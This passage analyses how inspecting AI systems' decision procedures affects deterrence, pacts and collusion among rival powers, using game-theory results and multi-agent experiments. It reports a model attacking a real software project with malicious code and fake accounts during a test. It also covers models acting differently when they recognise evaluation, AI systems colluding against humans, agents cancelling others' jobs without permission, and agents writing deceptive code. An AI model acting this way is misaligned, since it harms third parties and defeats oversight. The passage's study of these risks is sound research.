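Duclaux and colleagues extended program equilibrium to cover partial transparency. In their model, each program receives a belief instead of the other side's code. A belief is a list of the programs the other side might have submitted, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief the recipient gets for each program the other side could submit. If the recipient always learns the exact program, the model is the same as Tennenholtz's. If it gets the same belief whatever the other side submits, it learns nothing. Most real cases would fall in between, as when an inspector can question an AI system but can't see its learned numbers, or knows only which company built it.

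A program also needs a rule for acting on its belief, and Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold. For each candidate, the program works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that candidate. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level, α, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose A inspects B and concludes there is a 75% chance that B runs DupocBot, which cooperates only after proving that the other side will, and a 25% chance that B always defects. A would cooperate with DupocBot but not with a defector, so it cooperates if its caution level is 0.7 and defects if it is 0.8. Caution matters because A can be wrong about B. If B in fact always defects, an A with a caution level of 0.7 still cooperates and earns −1 while B earns 3. DupocBot could never be exploited this way under full transparency.

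B could exploit this deliberately if it could change what its program does without changing what A sees. Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. They prove that if both players can always make such a change, whatever program they have submitted and whatever action they want to take, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the game without inspection, leaving aside randomized strategies.

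To prove this, suppose that A and B both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B replaces its program with one that looks the same to A but defects. A still cooperates because it sees no difference, and B earns 3 instead of 2. Since B gains by switching, mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium.

An inspection can reveal a great deal and still be useless. A might learn how many chips B owns, how much it spends and most of what its code does. But if B can still change whether it attacks without changing anything A sees, A is no safer. Tests of an AI system can fail in the same way. If A sees only how B's system responds to test questions, the system could behave differently in every other situation. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter bad behavior only if the system can't tell them apart from real situations.

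### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested the idea on eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the others include DupocBot, CupodBot and TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot checks how its opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator and does the same. They listed the equilibria, then simulated populations of programs using replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and those that score above average become more common.

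With full transparency, there were three kinds of equilibrium. Both players could always cooperate and earn 2 each, always defect and earn 0, or choose at random among three programs, which led to mutual cooperation 61% of the time and an average payoff of 1.5. In simulations, however, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

That result depends somewhat on which programs take part. Adding two programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot, lowered the share of populations reaching full cooperation to 97.5%. Adding two more proof-searching programs brought it back to 100%. The outcomes of some match-ups among the original eight also depend on an unsolved question in logic about how long certain proofs must be. The main results assume one answer, and under the other, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

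The researchers then reduced transparency. They measured it as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that inspection removes, from 0 to 1. They also blurred the picture in two ways, by making it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike or programs whose code looks alike. The table gives the lowest level of transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

| Caution level (α) | Similar behavior looks alike | Similar code looks alike |
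|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a caution level of 0.8 and behavior as the source of confusion, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. A program with a caution level of 1 needs full transparency to cooperate because partial transparency always leaves some chance that it shouldn't trust the other program.

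At low transparency, when programs that behave alike were hard to tell apart, populations never settled down in three narrow ranges: a transparency of 0.03 at a caution level of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at 0.9. In these ranges they cycled among four programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Under the other answer to the question about proofs, cooperation at high caution levels could appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rose, and return later, so more inspection doesn't always mean more cooperation.

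These are small two-player games with hand-picked programs, and three great powers are not a large population in which successful programs spread, so the exact thresholds are a poor guide to states. The more general lesson is that better inspection may have no effect for a long time and then suddenly have a large one. Also, the cooperation that Duclaux and colleagues had in mind was collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, which people would want to prevent.

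A, B and C also face thresholds, and these differ according to what they are trying to do. The table uses the numbers from the earlier examples:

| Decision | What the power must believe | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back from attacking a rival (*G* = 5, *L* = 20, *s* = 0.1) | The rival would try to retaliate | 22% |
| Join an ally in fighting an aggressor | The ally will also join | 50% |
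| A joins B against C, with a war cost of 2 | B will not attack A afterward | 70% |
| A joins B against C, with a war cost of 4 | B will not attack A afterward | 88% |

Inspection that made each power 60% sure of the others' promises would be enough for deterrence and mutual defence, but not for the pact against C. In this example, partial transparency protects all three powers better than full transparency would. But if the prize for an unpunished attack were 80 instead of 5, deterrence would require 89% confidence, more than either pact against C would.

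A modest improvement in inspection could take A past its threshold. Suppose A is initially 40% sure that B's promise is binding. Its inspectors correctly recognize 90% of binding promises but mistake 30% of non-binding promises for binding ones. If they report that B's promise is binding, A's confidence rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or 67%, which is still below its threshold, so A stays out of the pact. If the inspectors mistook only 20% of non-binding promises for binding ones, the same report would raise A's confidence to 75%, and A would join the attack.

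### Commitments that rivals see imperfectly

A rival's prior expectations can also make inspection pointless. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing a commitment eliminates the advantage of committing first.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, worked through Bagwell's example with numbers. The payoffs can describe a dispute in which A chooses how heavily to arm, and B then gives way or resists:

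| | B gives way | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A arms heavily | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| A arms lightly | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Heavy arming lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B does, so if B can't see what A has done, A arms lightly, B resists, and each gets 4. If B can see perfectly, A arms heavily, B gives way, and A gets 5.

Suppose that B's information is correct 99% of the time. If B is certain that A has armed heavily, it will treat any report of light arming as an error and give way anyway. But then A can arm lightly and get 6, so B was wrong to be certain. There is therefore no equilibrium in which A always arms heavily. If neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium is the same as when B can't see at all, and A gets 4.

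Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomizing. With randomizing allowed, they found an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation whenever the noise is small. In the example, A arms heavily 99% of the time. A report of light arming is then equally likely to be true or false, so B can't dismiss it and gives way about half the time it sees one. A gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation.

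| Accuracy of B's information | How often A arms heavily, at best | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Always | 5 |
| 99% | 99% of the time | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 4.5 |
| Between 50% and 75% | Never | 4 |

The equilibrium in which A arms lightly and B resists exists whenever inspection is less than 100% accurate, so good inspection makes a commitment possible but doesn't guarantee that it will work. A also benefits from B having some doubt that A will keep its commitment. If everyone believed that a power always kept its commitments, nobody would pay attention to evidence that it had broken one.

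Later work mostly supports the reply. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that, for any number of players and almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives a small amount of noise. *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* found exceptions in games where the value of a commitment depends on prices that others set.

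A rival might also have to judge a power by its record. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) considers a player who sees only a limited number of the other's past choices. In one of its examples, the value of commitment disappears, while in another, limited observation can only help the player who commits. Rivals have few past crises from which to judge a nuclear power, and they may have none for a new AI system.

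Perfect observation may not be a coherent ideal. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* argues that no game can have perfectly observable strategies, because for any list of strategies one could invent a new one that reacts to everything on the list. Open-source game theory avoids this problem by limiting players to programs written as finite text, but then a program with limited time can't always work out what another program will do.

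### What an inspector could learn from a 2026 model

An inspector could question an AI system, watch it work, read the reasoning it writes out before acting, or study the learned numbers inside it. The last method comes closest to reading a decision procedure, but it is far from providing the kind of proof DupocBot looks for. Duclaux and colleagues proved results about twelve very short programs, and the proofs and the logic behind them fill about 159,000 lines of computer-checked code. They write that much work remains before their theory applies to large neural networks. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a neural network do, which might identify the parts of a model that other agents could reason about.

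Asking a model what it thinks of an action doesn't reliably show whether it will take that action. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. During one test the model tried to attack a real software project unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

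Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited its working notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer and the rules of the test.

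After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. Yet with all 16 additions, it attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

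The models' written reasoning was a weak guide too. The models had considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a real programmer using such an assistant might also have. A monitor reading this reasoning might accept the conclusion.

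B's AI system might sincerely tell A's inspectors that attacking C would be wrong, yet still attack C during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to answering questions than to long tasks, though they didn't test this.

A realistic simulation seems a better way to predict behavior, since Mythos 5 went on attacking in the replays as it had in the original test. A power with a copy of its rival's system could run it through thousands of simulated crises. But the copy would have to be unable to tell that the crises were simulated, which is already a problem. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it showed more awareness that it might be under evaluation. Its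 good behavior is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do in a real crisis.

### When only one side can read the other

Powers are unlikely to be equally good at inspection. Suppose that C, the strongest of the three, can read A, but A can't read C. C might have better researchers, more computing power to run simulations, or a design that is harder to analyze. One might expect C always to gain from this, but the result depends on what the two are trying to do:

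| Situation | Who gains when only C can read |
|---|---|
| Both want to cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat | Neither |
| A can bind itself to a demand | Often A |
| A can't bind itself | C |
| C can see A's hidden forces or random choices | C |
| C wants A's help to conquer B | B, because A refuses |

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if only one player can deviate undetectably, then in any equilibrium without randomizing, that player takes the action that is best for itself given what the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that C, the player nobody can read, defects. A then defects too, since cooperating with a defector earns −1 and defecting always earns at least 0. Each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated, so being unreadable hurts C as much as it hurts A. C would do better to open its decision procedure, if it could.

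A weak power can benefit when a stronger one reads it. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who can commit to a strategy the opponent knows, including a randomized one, does at least as well as when the two choose at the same time. Suppose that C and A are dividing 10 units, and that A would rather accept 1 than get nothing. If A has made no commitment, C can read that preference in A's program, offer 1 and keep 9. But if A has already bound itself to refuse anything below 4, C reads that too and offers 4. C can't respond with its own binding threat, because A can't check it.

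A's advantage disappears if C can see more than A's strategy. Suppose A has two data centers but can defend only one, and C can attack only one. A tosses a coin to choose which to defend. C picks the undefended center half the time if it can read only this rule, but every time if it can also read how the coin landed. Von Stengel and Zamir's result applies to A only in the first case. A therefore wants to show C its rules while hiding its forces and the results of its random choices, but a much stronger inspector might not let A choose what to hide.

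One-sided inspection can also prevent a conquest. In the world of 3, 4 and 5, only the weaker partner in a pact had to fear betrayal. For A and C to join against B, A must therefore be able to check C's promise not to betray it, while C needs to know only that A will join the attack. If only C can inspect its partner, A stays out and B survives. If A could also inspect C, the pact would become possible, provided that C couldn't revoke its promise. Letting the weak inspect the strong can thus help the strong recruit partners, even though it sounds like a safeguard. B should pay attention if C suddenly lets A inspect it.

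### Agreements that people can't join

The widest gap in the ability to inspect might be between advanced AI systems and humanity. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't reason reliably about superintelligences' code and so couldn't take part in agreements among them. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and not with humanity.

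The systems wouldn't need to like each other or share goals. Suppose two systems each want to control the world's resources, but people still control both systems. If the systems do nothing, neither gets any resources. If they take control together and toss a coin for everything, each has a 50% chance of getting it all. Both prefer the coin toss unless one's gain is exactly the other's loss. They only need to be able to trust each other to honor the result.

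AI systems could leave people out of their agreements without any hostility. Suppose each system follows a mutual-defence program that promises never to attack anyone who can read its code well enough to confirm the promise and who has verifiably made the same promise. Other superintelligences would qualify, but people wouldn't, because they can't read the code well enough or open their own minds to inspection.

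One objection to Yudkowsky's conclusion is that two systems that each want to remake the world will eventually fight, so any alliance between them is temporary. One of them might just as well ally with people against the other. The prospect of a later fight also kept A out of a pact with B. Here too, the objection is much weaker if the systems can read each other's code and make a binding promise to share the gains. His conclusion therefore depends on how well they could inspect each other. He also expects such systems to predict one another by modelling how the others think, which might not require access to code.

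Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on any of this. He thinks powerful groups often combine against weaker ones, even when they hate each other, because they can communicate with one another faster and in more detail. He imagines a tribe that tries to play two rival colonial empires against each other by making one of them a sensible offer. The empires know each other's history and talk constantly, so they soon find out what the tribe is doing, make each other better offers, and divide its land.

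Suppose the tribe meets each empire once a month, while the empires meet each other every day. For every offer the tribe makes, the empires have about 30 chances to outbid it. AI systems that exchanged messages in milliseconds would have a far greater advantage over human negotiators. Ruthenis's argument is persuasive that the weaker party would get a worse deal, but less persuasive that it would get nothing. He picks examples that fit, such as oligarchs and colonizers, and doesn't count cases where a weaker party played stronger rivals off against each other. A weaker party would also keep some bargaining power if it had something that neither rival could get elsewhere.

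The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that collusion among AI systems requires particular conditions, and that the people who deploy the systems can withhold those conditions. Besides being highly capable, the systems would need aims that reach beyond their current task, a prospect of sharing the gains, and reason to expect the others to go along. People could instead use systems for limited tasks, such as engineering design, planning, or attacking and defending a design to find its weaknesses, with limits on time and resources. Drexler argued that ruling out this approach would require something like a theorem, not general claims about what "smart entities" would do.

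The results on partial transparency give Drexler some support. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, the designer chose how much each program could learn about the others, and full cooperation never appeared below the transparency threshold in the main analysis. But the least cautious programs needed very little information. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was as low as 0.07. Systems built from the same model would also start out knowing a good deal about one another.

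Variety among the systems could matter even more. If 20 systems each had an independent 95% chance of joining a conspiracy, the chance that all of them would join would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they were all copies of one model and always made the same choice, the chance would be 95%. People could therefore make collusion less likely by using systems trained in different ways by different builders, though systems that reason well might still reach the same conclusions.

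Yudkowsky accepted that no formal proof was likely and that people could probably keep relatively weak systems from cooperating with one another. He asked what those systems would do to stop someone from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that people could use them to build strong defences first, since defenders can begin earlier and gather far more resources. Another participant doubted that anyone could develop such limited systems before less careful builders produced a general one. The disagreement is thus mostly about how much time people would have, which can't be answered with game theory.

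Yudkowsky also argued that people who could read an AI system well enough to join its agreements wouldn't need to play several systems against each other, because they could build one they trusted. This argument is too strong if inspection comes in degrees. A system's goals might remain unclear long after inspectors could be fairly confident about a few of its actions. People might be confident enough to rely on deterrence, or to make limited agreements with AI systems, without ever being sure enough to hand one of them control.

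Governments would still have to give AI systems a way to check their promises. Nobody can inspect a president's mind, but a government could commit itself through a machine that automatically releases computing power or money once an AI system has kept its side of a bargain. The system could read the machine's code, but it would also need assurance that officials couldn't switch the machine off after getting what they wanted.

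## Evidence from software agents and blockchain markets

Machines that automatically carry out promises already exist on a small scale. Game-playing agents have signed contracts that the game enforced, language models have read each other's programs before choosing a move, and people have locked large sums into contracts that run on blockchains. None of these parties is a power, but some of the games and markets have three or more sides, so they show who gains when only some parties can rely on each other's promises.

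### Who loses when two agents can sign

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) trained agents by trial and error on a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own color and on each turn must either give one of them to another player or throw it away. When all the players have run out of their own chips, whoever has collected the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for the lead share it.

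Giving away a chip helps a rival and brings nothing in return, so a selfish player throws away every chip. If all three do that, they tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who swapped chips would beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would be tempted to take the other's chip and throw away its own.

Without contracts, the agents stopped giving, and the games ended in three-way draws. Hughes and colleagues then let agents propose contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner and a move for each of them, and if two agents made matching offers, the game forced both to comply. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two split the prize evenly and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, their rewards swung widely during training as they competed for a place in the winning pair.

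The result was similar when the game fined agents for breaking a contract instead of forcing them to keep it. The agents first signed contracts in which both sides promised to throw chips away. Later they learned to sign contracts to swap them, and two of the agents again shared the prize.

In Gifting, two agents can take everything from the third without losing anything. This matches the world of 3, 4 and 5 with a war cost of zero, where no peace is coalition-proof, so the agents did what the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't test whether a positive war cost would have protected the third agent. It also allowed contracts only between pairs, so the three agents couldn't sign a mutual-defence pact.

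Diplomacy is a richer test, because seven players fight over a map of Europe and need each other's armies to advance. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let pairs of agents sign contracts covering only the next turn. When the contracts fixed both sides' exact moves, agents that could sign them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't, compared with up to 1.56 times as often when partners promised only not to attack each other. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could sign.

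Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding. Agents that broke promises whenever it helped them won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them. The honest agents did much better once they punished a cheat by playing to reduce its chances for the rest of the game. When most players did this, the simple cheats won less often than the punishers.

Finally, the researchers tuned a cheating agent to break its peace contracts at the best moment. It kept 99.8% of them. In the few games where it broke one, it did so on about turn 82 of 101, when the others had become too weak to retaliate, and it won 53% of those games. Part of that success must come from the agent already being strong when it broke the contract. Its overall advantage over the punishers was only 1.7%.

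Punishment therefore kept agents honest while there were enough other players to carry it out. After A and B have destroyed C, nobody is left to punish B for turning on A. The tuned cheat's timing suggests that A is right to want a promise B cannot break, not just a record of good behavior.

### Language models that read programs

A power gains little from access to a rival's code unless it can tell what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability in large language models. They gave the models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every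 name in the code. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

This accuracy would be enough for some of the pacts in the earlier examples. Suppose half of all promises are binding, and the reader makes mistakes equally often in both directions. If it reports that B's promise is binding, A can be 88% confident that it is. A needed 70% confidence to join B against C at a war cost of 2, and about 88% at a cost of 4. But nobody wrote the test programs to mislead a reader, and a program that made decisions for a great power would be far longer. o4-mini dates from 2025, though, and newer models would probably score higher.

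Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs for pairs of agents that played ten matches in a row. Before writing its next program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous match. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents often wrote code to mislead whoever read it, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost a few points to the other two kinds.

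The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong color, plain score-maximizers took over completely. More than one outcome was thus possible with readable code, as the commitment folk theorem suggests.

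The programs also used the opponent's code less as the matches went on, because the agents could learn from earlier results instead. Reading code may therefore matter most between parties that have no history with each other, or that will meet only once.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, addressed the problem that one neural network can't make sense of another's learned numbers, which inspectors of AI systems also face. They had each agent act through a program in ordinary code, and used a language model to rewrite that program in response to the other agent's. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative grid game. Because the agents mainly needed to coordinate, the results are weak evidence about rivals. But they suggest how a power with an unreadable AI system could make itself easier to inspect. It could have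 the system write a short program to govern a particular decision, then show the program to its rivals.

There seems to be no published experiment in which three or more agents read one another's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested only pairs, and suggest that future work could study how two agents might team up to beat a third. Duclaux and colleagues' study of partial transparency also had only two players. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) says that research on language models and games more broadly has mostly dealt with two players or fixed groups. The experiments so far therefore don't show whether readable programs would lead A, B and C to a mutual-defence pact or to an attack on one of them.

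### Contracts between language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested contracts in groups of up to three. They ran six language models through four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. With no way to commit, all the models except the oldest defected almost every time. The researchers then tried several arrangements that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

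| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partner each round, with records of past behavior | 23% to 32% |
| Same partner for many rounds | 59% |
| Mediator whose full plan everyone can read | 70% |
| Contract that sets payments for each action | 80% |

Mediators and contracts, the two arrangements that rely on readable commitments, did best. The models designed them themselves, then voted on which to use. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful models spread, the share rose to 99% or more under contracts, mediators and repeated play with the same partner.

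The three-player game could not have shown a pact against a third party, however, because two players gain nothing by cooperating without the third. Each player gets 1.5 if all three contribute to a common fund and 1 if nobody does. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. Gifting is the opposite case, since cooperation there benefits the players involved only if it leaves someone out. The contrast between the two results suggests that the effect of contracts depends heavily on whether the parties can create wealth together or only take it from someone else.

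Language models are also poor at making contracts without help. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that they negotiated worse deals than a simple concession rule and left out useful provisions for changes in circumstances. They also broke contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. Models like these could not trust each other to keep an agreement, so any pact between them would need outside enforcement.

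The way a contract is enforced may matter too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models negotiate agreements in a game where they move around and exchange chips. Code enforces the agreement in some versions, while in another the agreement stays in ordinary language and a separate model judges any questions that come up. A judge can handle cases that nobody foresaw, which is why Myerson wanted neutral observers to interpret deterrent threats. But a judge also makes a pact less certain for A, which must predict the judge's decisions as well as B's behavior.

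### One agent for everyone or one for each

Dai expected AI systems to merge because separate agents waste effort on bargaining and checking. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) offers some evidence on how large that waste is. The researchers set up 77 situations in which several people needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In one arrangement, a single agent served everybody. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could usually message each other. The researchers did not test agents that could inspect each other's decision procedures.

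The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives results for three of them, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study. The scores are percentages of the best possible result for the group:

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One agent per person, with the best added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent with 4 or 8 people, but not with 16 |
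| Programmers trying to merge code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Patients needing urgent appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The teams failed for several reasons. In the computing task, many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. Among agents based on Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back others' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while those based on Opus 5 never did.

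Delays in reading messages caused problems when agents placed a joint order for food or lodging. The agent placing the order was sent the key request in almost every run, but had it in view before committing in only about half to two thirds of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked agents from ordering while they had unread messages. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 45% when rerun without it. Powers that rush into binding commitments face a similar danger, and a rule against committing before reading the other side's latest message might reduce it.

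These results support part of Dai's argument, since one agent that knew everyone's needs did better than several that had to tell each other their needs. But the last column of the table weakens the case for merging, because the separate agents often matched or beat the single agent once they had a shared order of priorities, clearer instructions or a team leader. In the computing task, even a leader that could only give advice was enough for teams of four and eight. Separate powers might get much of the benefit of a merger from a narrow agreement on priorities.

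The comparison also leaves out the hardest parts of a merger. Everyone could trust the single agent with their request, and nobody had to give up military forces. The scores also measure the group's total result, which can be high even when one member gets nothing. In the programming task, there wasn't enough time to merge everyone's code, so the rules that reached 97% had the agents drop the least valuable contribution at the start. A successor that maximized the combined goals of A, B and C might treat the weakest of them the same way.

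### How Ethereum's validators came to outsource their work

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can alter it. Some blockchains let people publish smart contracts, which are programs that anyone can read and that run as written. A smart contract can hold A's money and pay it to B if B keeps its promise. Smart contracts are therefore the closest thing in everyday use to conditional commitments. However, they can control only what is recorded on the ledger, so they can't monitor or seize a data center.

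Ethereum is the largest blockchain for such contracts. The computers that maintain it, called validators, each put down a deposit, and every twelve seconds the network picks one of them at random to add the next block of transactions. The order of transactions can be worth a lot of money. For example, someone who knows a large purchase is about to push up a price can profit by buying first. Finding the most profitable order takes skill and fast computers, which most validators don't have.

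Since September 2022, most validators have therefore sold this work to specialists called builders. A typical sale has five steps:

1. Traders look for profitable orderings and send their transactions privately to builders, with an offer of payment.
2. Each builder puts together a complete block and bids for the right to have the validator use it.
3. A relay, a go-between that both sides trust, checks the blocks. It shows the validator the highest bid and a fingerprint of the block, but not the contents.
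4. The validator signs the fingerprint. If it signs a different block for the same turn, it loses part of its deposit.
5. The relay releases the block, and the validator collects the payment.

The designers wanted small validators to earn as much per block as large ones, so that validating would stay spread among many operators. But block building became concentrated, and by late 2024 three builders were producing roughly nine in ten blocks.

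Readable commitments could be part of the reason a single builder has been able to sell to almost the whole network. Validators can buy blocks from strangers only because the signature and the deposit stop validators from stealing the builders' work. Without that protection, a builder would have to deal with validators it trusted or do the validating itself.

Economies of scale are the other explanation. A builder that wins more often is more useful to traders, so they send it more private transactions, which help it win again. Trading firms that run their own builders can also bid more, because they profit from the trades inside the block.

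The second explanation better accounts for why so few builders won. All builders can use the same commitments, so they can't explain why one beats another. But the commitments probably let the advantages of scale apply across a larger market. Something similar could happen among AI powers without anyone plotting it. If reliable contracts let every country buy its planning or research from whichever AI system was best, one supplier might end up serving most of them.

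The comparison is limited because C would have no second chance after a conquest, whereas a builder that loses an auction can bid again twelve seconds later, and anyone can become a builder without permission. The system is also not purely self-enforcing, since traders, builders and validators all depend on the relay, a go-between, to behave honestly.

### Buying votes and limiting coordination

Smart contracts also make it easier to buy votes. Many blockchain projects decide how to spend money or change their rules through public votes, often with one vote per coin. A contract can hold a bribe and automatically pay anyone whose recorded vote matches the buyer's wishes, so neither side has to trust the other. Since 2021, projects have openly paid coin holders this way for votes that direct rewards on Curve, an exchange that runs on Ethereum.

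Votes can be bought for far less than the harm they do. Suppose a proposal would cost each of 1,000 voters $100, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that their vote will decide the result. Each voter then expects to lose only $1 by selling. A buyer who offers $2 each to 501 voters can pass the proposal for $1,002, even though it costs the voters $100,000 in total.

In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin uses vote-selling to argue that decentralized systems depend on limits to coordination. He thinks the world would be better off if everyone could coordinate with everyone, but that not every step in that direction is an improvement. Companies that fix prices, for example, coordinate at their customers' expense. Buterin's model is a majority game, in which any group with more than half the votes can take a fixed prize and divide it. Whatever the division,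 some other majority would gain by taking the prize and dividing it differently. A, B and C fell into the same endless bidding at a war cost of 2, except that here nobody loses anything in the fighting. Buterin concludes that a stable system has to make it hard to organize such majorities.

The secret ballot prevents vote buying because voters can't prove to a buyer how they voted. Smart contracts make vote buying easier when votes are public. Mutual inspection would likewise make it easier for powers to organize an attack, since one could prove to another that it will join. To prevent this, the powers might agree that their programs may contain binding promises to keep the peace, but none to join an attack. They would still have to detect general rules that produce an attack without mentioning one.

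Blockchains have mostly survived even though a few large companies could in principle attack them together. Buterin describes a conference panel whose members controlled about 90% of Bitcoin's computing power. He thinks such companies may hold back because they feel an attack would be wrong, cannot agree on how to share the gains, or worry that one of them will expose the plan. Users can also leave. After a hostile takeover of the Steem blockchain, its users started a copy called Hive and deleted most of the coins that had voted for the takeover.

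Commitments that others can read would weaken some of these barriers. If A could verify that B's program would not back out of a plot or reveal it, A would risk less by joining, and a contract could settle in advance how to divide the gains. Blockchain users can escape by quickly copying the ledger, but a power like C can't copy its factories after A and B have taken them.

Inspection could also help outsiders detect collusion. Buterin gives the example of three sellers who would each charge between $5 and $10 if they acted alone, and between $8 and $13 if they colluded. A price of $8.75 is possible either way, so an investigator can't tell from the price whether there was a deal. If the sellers used programs to set prices and the investigator could read their code, the deal might be visible there. Whether inspection helps the colluders or their victims would then depend partly on who can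 read the programs and whether they can do so before the plan takes effect.
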